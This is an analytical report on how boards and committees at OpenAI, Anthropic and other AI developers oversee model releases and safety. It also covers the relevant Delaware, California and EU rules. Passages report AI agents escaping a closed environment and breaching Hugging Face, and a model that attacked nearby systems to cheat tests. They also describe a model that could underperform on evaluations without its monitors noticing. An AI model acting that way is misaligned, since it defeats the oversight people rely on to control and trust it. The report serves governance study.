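Staff first test what a model can do. If the model reaches a level called High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. If the model reaches the next level, Critical, the company needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Staff describe the results in one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.

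The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI managers. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members for a year at a time and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision within the group.

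The chief executive or his designate then decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. He can also act without the group, so it cannot "filibuster" a decision by never finishing its work. This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible, but it also means that the experts who advise on a release owe their positions to the person whose plans they may have to oppose.

The Safety and Security Committee receives "visibility into processes". It may review decisions and demand reports from management, and the full board may reverse a decision. But the framework's decision procedure does not require OpenAI to wait for the committee before releasing a model. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but by then people may have misused it.

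In a hypothetical case, a tester has tried only one of six ways to get around a safeguard, and her report says so. If the summaries given to the committee omit this, as they omitted the wholesaler's unexamined sites, the committee has the right to demand her report, but its members must first suspect that she left some methods untried.

As of September 2026, OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, before the memorandum, according to Not For Private Gain. The framework therefore does not describe the committee's power to halt a release or its new place in the foundation.

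### Delays that the committee requested

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he had to answer under oath at the trial of Musk's suit. He testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions or requests for more data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that he had met no pushback.

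This is the best public evidence that the committee has used its powers. It also suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, though the framework does not guarantee this. Even Not For Private Gain, which criticises much of OpenAI's conduct, finds that the company complies with this part of the memorandum.

However, Kolter was describing his own committee's record, and the excerpts quoted in Not For Private Gain do not identify the models or the length of the delays. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. The two formal requests are also a poor measure of the committee's influence. If managers expect it to object to weak evidence, they will bring stronger evidence or postpone the release themselves, and the committee will seldom need to use its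 formal power.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The committee could not use its power to halt releases, because no release was pending and the model mainly responsible was never meant for the public. Its authority over model development covered the incident, but the committee could use it only if somebody told it there was a problem.

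OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant what the team had seen was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

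Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know whether the committee had heard about any of these signs. If the leaders in charge did not understand them, they could hardly have explained them to the committee, which would then have had to learn of them from the team or from someone who examined the original records. OpenAI's staff can report suspected breaches of the framework, but an engineer first has to recognise an odd observation as a possible breach.

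More is public about the committee's role after the incident. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the committee and briefing it regularly on new controls. It also promised to discuss the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. These are the company's descriptions, and they don't show what the committee asked for or whether it changed anything. Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Altman to request a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

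OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The two organisations published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's, so the committee did not have to rely on the company's summary of their findings. OpenAI had said beforehand that the outside report would disclose the terms of the engagement. Publication gave the two organisations some of the protection the Baker Panel had at BP.

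METR and Redwood examined how the models behaved. Even an excellent answer to that question could leave a board uninformed about another danger, as with the consultants who examined BP's legal compliance. The committee also needed to know why the observations from May had not reached anyone who understood them, which OpenAI investigated itself. OpenAI's public statements do not show whether the committee helped choose METR and Redwood or set their task.

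The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. When the most severe alerts arrive, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's published summary of these rules includes no requirement to notify the committee.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

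On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. No earlier model had done so. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

In this situation, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not done so and was improvising Astra's protections instead of applying a standard written in advance.

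In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI argues that it respected the purpose of the rule because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened and tested its protections, and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had stopped some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

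These steps were costly and count in OpenAI's favour. But a standard written after the tests is less useful to an overseer. If the framework had listed the safeguards for a Critical model a year earlier, even a non-expert director could have asked for proof of each one. Instead, the committee had to judge whether a new set of protections was good enough while management was preparing to launch.

Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, mentions the committee. The committee may have approved Astra, reviewed it without a formal decision, or asked for some of the delays. The release therefore does not prove that the committee cleared the model.

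In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users.

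A decision to hold back a product is more believable than a decision to launch one, because it goes against the company's commercial interest. It suggests that somebody's safety judgment influenced the outcome, but Jain's statement does not show whether that was the staff's, Altman's or the committee's. Managers may have stopped the model themselves, which would mean the internal process worked and the committee had no need to act. Or they may have been ready to release it until the committee objected and corrected a failure in that process. The attorneys general would want to know which happened, but they cannot tell from the announcement.

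OpenAI has also reorganised the people who produce the committee's evidence. It dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*. That page is a machine-written summary of press reports, so it is weak evidence about the details or the motive. Moving specialists into other teams can put them closer to the work they assess, but it can also leave nobody assessing the risks as a whole. The committee's role in the change is unknown, but it would at least need to know who now runs each test and whether that person's manager is also responsible for releasing the model on time.

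### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. The foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

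Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment seems to satisfy another term of the memorandum, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second director who sits only on the foundation's board.

A footnote to the announcement states that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. That title belongs to his government post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the recusal most naturally applies to his work there. On that reading, he can still do the committee's main work of examining OpenAI's models, but he can't help the government evaluate any company's models.

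He knows from his years at OpenAI how the company does research and which questions its staff would find awkward. But he may share some of their assumptions, and he will be judging methods that grew partly out of his own work. Still, the committee no longer depends on a single expert, because he and Kolter can dispute each other's reasoning.

### What expertise adds to the company's own evidence

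The statements about Astra show where technical knowledge helps. OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra did not try it in any. A non-expert would probably find this reassuring, and it is good evidence of improvement.

An expert would ask how many tests there were, since the percentages alone do not show it. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 100 runs on average. It would get through 100 independent tests without misbehaving about 37 per cent of the time, and 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time. If the company then ran 1,000 copies of it, about ten would misbehave. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and judging whether they do takes much more knowledge.

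Expertise matters even more when two findings affect each other. In its *Safety overview*, OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told it to, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the company's monitors noticing. A non-expert might not think to ask whether the second finding weakens the first, as an expert would. A model that can hide its behaviour may also look better aligned than it is. OpenAI's answer is that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when told to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model in other tests. Unlike most directors, Kolter and Christiano are equipped to judge that answer.

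Both examples depend on facts that OpenAI disclosed. The signs from May 2026 were a different problem because they never reached the committee, and expertise doesn't help members interpret what they haven't seen. An expert may guess better where to look, but still needs time and people to investigate.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners take this as a sign that he undervalues the foundation's oversight. But he was answering a question about staff for safety research, so the remark is weaker evidence of his views on oversight than they suggest.

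Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who helped create the campaign, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed him at his home, so he had little reason to praise it. The memorandum obliges the company to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Staff on loan from OpenAI would bring useful knowledge, but they would expect to return to the managers they had been checking. A few people whom only the committee could hire and dismiss would be more independent.

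Such staff would have plenty to examine. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models throughout training and testing. When a model reached the open internet from a closed environment in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The company then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. If this account is accurate, OpenAI now detects such events far faster than it did in July.

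The committee could check management's account without waiting for another emergency. Each month, its staff could pick 50 random alerts from the original log, read what the models did, and compare the times of the alarm, the human response and any decision to restart. The log contains only what the monitors noticed, so staff could also plant a few harmless test incidents. Kolter and Christiano would be well placed to design them, and the other members could understand a count of how many were planted and how many were found.

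## Board oversight at Anthropic and other AI developers, and what the law requires

OpenAI's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. Anthropic relies more on how its directors are chosen. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of them.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, describes who controls the company. Its safety policy describes who decides whether to release a model and who hears about the decision afterwards.

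### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, Stokel-Walker reports. The seven co-founders decide who fills the other three seats because they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. They vote through Founder LLC, which owns a single share carrying all these votes. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of the ordinary shares on sale to the public have the other 49.9 per cent.

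The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that, under the prospectus, the trust exercises its authority through the board. If the trustees stopped believing Amodei, they would have to either persuade a majority of the directors to remove him or appoint directors who would.

OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive in 2023, and most of them lost their own seats within days. Anthropic's investors cannot vote out the trustees or the directors the trustees choose. But investors still have influence because they supply money, and employees have influence because they can threaten to leave. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see what happened at OpenAI happening at Anthropic.

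The trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. The trust's independence from the founders is less certain, because they helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

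The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the filing that contains the prospectus. Stokel-Walker says more generally that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties.

If that reading is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but less so against the company's managers, because they include several founders. Employees could then decide a dispute between the trust and management. They may care more about safety than investors do, but OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

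Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules on independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominations and governance committee. Most listed companies must fill that committee with independent directors, so a structure meant to restrain management has allowed a manager onto it. The effect is probably small for the four board seats that the trust fills.

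### What the trustees and directors know about AI

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a body of five trustees whose fields would include AI safety. After Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, the trust had four trustees, none of them an AI researcher. Anthropic listed their fields as global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

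Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer, has the background closest to the subject. According to Anthropic, he co-led California's working group on advanced AI models and served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the social effects of computing.

The trust used to have a technical specialist, Paul Christiano. TheWrap named him among the trustees in 2023, and he now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. In thezvi's judgment, the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may suit its main task, because choosing and judging directors takes less technical knowledge than judging a model, but it means the trustees depend on their directors for technical judgment.

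Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research, so the committee is non-expert in AI.

Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. A drug company has to say in advance what a trial will measure and then convince a regulator with the results, so a director with that background may be quick to notice when managers choose the standard after seeing the data. His experience is less helpful for judging tests of AI models, which, unlike drugs, may behave differently because they are being tested.

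### Who decides on a release

Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is more definite. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the protections against them. Staff draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

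The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for developing and releasing models can go ahead. After that, they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.

Directors seldom receive staff criticism of a report along with the report itself. If someone at the hypothetical drug wholesaler had objected that nobody had examined 37 of the 40 sites, the board might have read the objection. At least 200 employees also receive the full Risk Report, so people who know what was left out may notice that it is missing.

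But the board hears after management has decided, and the Risk Reports are not timed to model launches. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model, but the policy's rule about notifying the board and the trust covers only the Risk Reports.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, like a CISO, reports on their own work. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives complaints that the company has broken it.

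The board and the trust must approve the report themselves in one situation, when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose it. The rule is sensible, since every developer could use its competitors' conduct to excuse its own. But managers write the report, so they have a large say in whether that argument appears to play "a major role". A director without technical training could test this by asking whether the decision would have been the same if Anthropic had no competitors.

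Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the protections required at future levels of capability. Anthropic found these lists too rigid, and the current version instead recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the danger is under control. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It promises to make such an argument itself only in certain situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors in building an extremely capable model. An expert may prefer an argument because a list can leave out what matters. But a non-expert has to ask someone else whether an argument is sound, while she can at least check for herself that each item on a list exists. In 2024 Anthropic preferred not to have the board approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often.

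The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that goes to the board and the trust, partly makes up for this. One goal is for Anthropic's own testers to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. A director can ask how many each group found and how serious they were. But Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments", and the managers who pursue them also propose them.

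### What the board and the trust can find out for themselves

The trust's original terms gave it advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum. In April 2026 it gained three more rights (Anthropic, 2026): management must brief it regularly, it can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the choice of reviewers requires its approval. The board only has to be consulted on that choice.

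The right to order a review is the most valuable of the three, because the trustees can use it without knowing what is wrong. Under the policy, reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see everything except what the law prevents the company from sharing, and they may publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them.

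Without such a request, the policy requires a review only when the public version of the report omits information that an outside researcher would consider important and the report also covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it would likely cause the pace of AI progress to double. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. A model could be dangerous in other ways long before it meets that bar.

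The timing could also weaken a review. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within another 30 days. Their findings may arrive 37 days after the directors get the report, possibly after a vote on it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report. The directors can avoid the problem by withholding approval until they have read the review.

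Anthropic may also give different sections to different reviewers. This lets specialists examine what they know best, but it may leave no outsider who has read the whole report. At least one outsider should read all of it, because one finding can weaken another. For example, OpenAI found Astra better behaved but harder to monitor, and the second finding weakens the first.

Employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including those that the company investigated and dismissed. Including dismissed reports matters because even an honest investigator can make a mistake. How much directors learn depends on how detailed the update is, and they would learn almost nothing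 from "four reports, none substantiated".

About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm does not judge whether the resulting decisions were good, so its review resembles the review that consultants made of BP's legal compliance before the Texas City explosion.

Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under the policy shows the limits of such checks. The company had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. It considered the risk minimal in both cases. Anyone could find the delay by checking dates, but only someone who knows how to test models could find the missing techniques, which could make a model look less capable than it was.

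The table compares these bodies with the two at OpenAI.

| Body | Who appoints it | Technical expertise | Source of information | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders helped choose the first trustees; trustees elect later ones | No AI researcher in July 2026 | Briefings from management; outside reviews on request | Can replace four directors; must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk |
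| Anthropic's board, with its safety and risk committee | The trust fills four seats; the founders' votes decide the other three | No AI researcher on the committee | Risk Reports after management's decision; quarterly updates on staff complaints | Legal authority over management; must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | Two AI safety specialists | Reports it can demand from management | Can halt a release |
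| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | Managers who review the company's test results | The staff's own reports | Advises the chief executive |

OpenAI's committee has more technical knowledge and more direct power. If it doubts the evidence for one model, it can delay that model without affecting anything else. Anthropic's trust would have to work through the directors, and there may not be enough time for that before a launch. But the trust is better placed to act when the doubt concerns the chief executive, because it can change the board that supervises him. Its right to an outside review also makes it less dependent on what managers choose to tell it.

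### What twelve companies have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes risk management in AI. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

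Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20 per cent and combining the best practices would have given a score of 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, while some ways of analysing AI risks still have to be invented. If so, a board has little excuse for waiting to hire an auditor, because doing so doesn't depend on new research.

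Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, which earned it 75 per cent on that criterion. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25 per cent for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Anthropic's officer has written duties but makes the main decisions together with the chief executive, so directors shouldn't take the company's score as evidence of an independent channel.

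Many of the policies also left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", which gives directors no firm commitment to hold managers to. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, which is one of the few technical-sounding questions that a non-expert board can and should help to answer.

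These scores grade documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Companies also earn more points for having a commitment than for its quality. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the paper, also led the work from which the paper takes its ideal of good risk management, so a low score partly means that a company disagrees with SaferAI. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the assessment first appeared, so its score may no longer apply.

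Google, Meta and xAI were among the twelve, and none of them mentioned a risk officer. Their directors are also in a weaker position than Anthropic's because of the rights their shareholders hold. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Directors at these companies have the same legal authority over management as any others, but those who use it against a founder's wishes can expect to lose their seats. None of the three companies has a body like Anthropic's trust that could keep them on the board.

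### What Delaware and securities law ask of Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors that this balancing may lead it to delay or give up opportunities. The legal form allows directors to forgo profit for safety, but it doesn't give them any more information to help them decide when to do so.

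Delaware law protects directors who strike this balance if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. People whom a model might harm cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and section 367 of the Delaware Code normally requires them to hold 2 per cent of the shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic that KSL reported before the flotation, that would be $30 billion. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough, so the flotation has made Anthropic's directors easier to challenge.

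The sale of shares also brought a duty to investigate, one of the few legal duties under which directors are expected to test what they are told. Under the federal Securities Act of 1933, directors can be personally liable for material errors in the document that registers new shares. An outside director's main defence is that, after a reasonable investigation, she had reasonable grounds to believe the document was accurate. Trusting management may not be enough for statements that come from managers rather than from an independent expert such as the auditor.

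The duty covers what the company tells investors, which may include little about the gravest dangers. In thezvi's reading, the filing mentions threats to human survival only briefly and plays them down. A court would find it hard to rule a vague statement false. A director could still compare the filing with the latest Risk Report and ask managers to explain any difference in tone or substance.

### California's law and reports from staff

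California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must also cover models used only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

A fine of that size would hardly deter the largest companies. According to thezvi, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Embarrassment and lawsuits probably deter them more.

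SB 53 may have a larger effect through Delaware corporate law. Shapira considers it unsettled whether directors' duty of oversight covers dangers that break no law. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a company to break its own safety framework, so a shareholder could argue that directors who ignored signs of a breach had ignored lawbreaking, as in the case of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. No court appears to have ruled on this argument. The risk of such lawsuits would also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since vague commitments are harder to break.

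SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who handle the most serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports and its responses with its directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, that person does not receive it. Management also sees the reports, so the channel isn't wholly independent, but managers may not withhold them from the board.

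The process protects only employees responsible for assessing or dealing with critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices something odd may not be covered. She also has to recognise a danger before she can report it, which may have been part of the difficulty at OpenAI in May 2026.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and to send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require developers to send the board copies, but any director can ask for them. Because the state can penalise false statements, management may be more candid in the summaries than in its slides for the board. Directors should ask management to explain any risk that looks more serious in the summaries than in the slides.

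### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to society. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

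That chapter shapes a company's own oversight more than California's law does. Under it, signatories should make a body such as a board committee or an independent council responsible for overseeing systemic risk. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, should provide assurance that the company's measures are adequate. Both should have enough staff, money and information to do this work.

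A company could meet these terms with a committee of non-experts and an internal auditor who has never tested a model. But the code helps a doubtful director, who can point to the company's commitment to a regulator if management refuses her committee the staff it needs. The AI Office receives the framework and the company's reports on its models directly, but has no duty to tell the board what it thinks of them.

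In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. In principle, it offers directors more than a published framework does, because an auditor can examine what a company does. The benefit to a board depends on who hires the auditor. A board committee could hire the auditor without waiting for a law, as audit committees already hire the financial auditor.

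The auditor will also need a standard to audit against. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but AI safety has few settled rules of that kind. If the AI auditor can check only whether the company followed its own policy, a company with a vague policy will pass easily. Directors should therefore decide what the auditor may examine, and whether she may say that the policy itself is too weak, before they rely on the audit.

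### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working inside an AI company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company confirms that it will do this unilaterally but says that any slowdown in development must be industry-wide.

An embedded evaluator could learn things that an occasional reviewer, who reads a finished report, would miss. Working on site with access to the logs, the evaluator could have seen OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May 2026 and asked what the agents were doing. The evaluator would also see tests that were left out of reports.

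A promise to admit evaluators doesn't settle who will receive their findings. If they report to the company's safety team, managers can soften the findings before the board hears them. If they report to a regulator or publish their work, the board may learn of a problem no sooner than everyone else. BP's refinery monitor reported to the chair of the board's safety committee. An AI company could have its evaluators do the same and give them the right to contact the chair at any time.

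The evaluator's terms of employment matter as much as her access. After years among the company's researchers, she may come to share their assumptions, so the board could replace its evaluator every two or three years. She should also be free to examine models that management doesn't consider risky, since BP's monitor never examined drilling. If only the committee can end her contract, managers who dislike her questions will have to explain to the directors why they want her removed.
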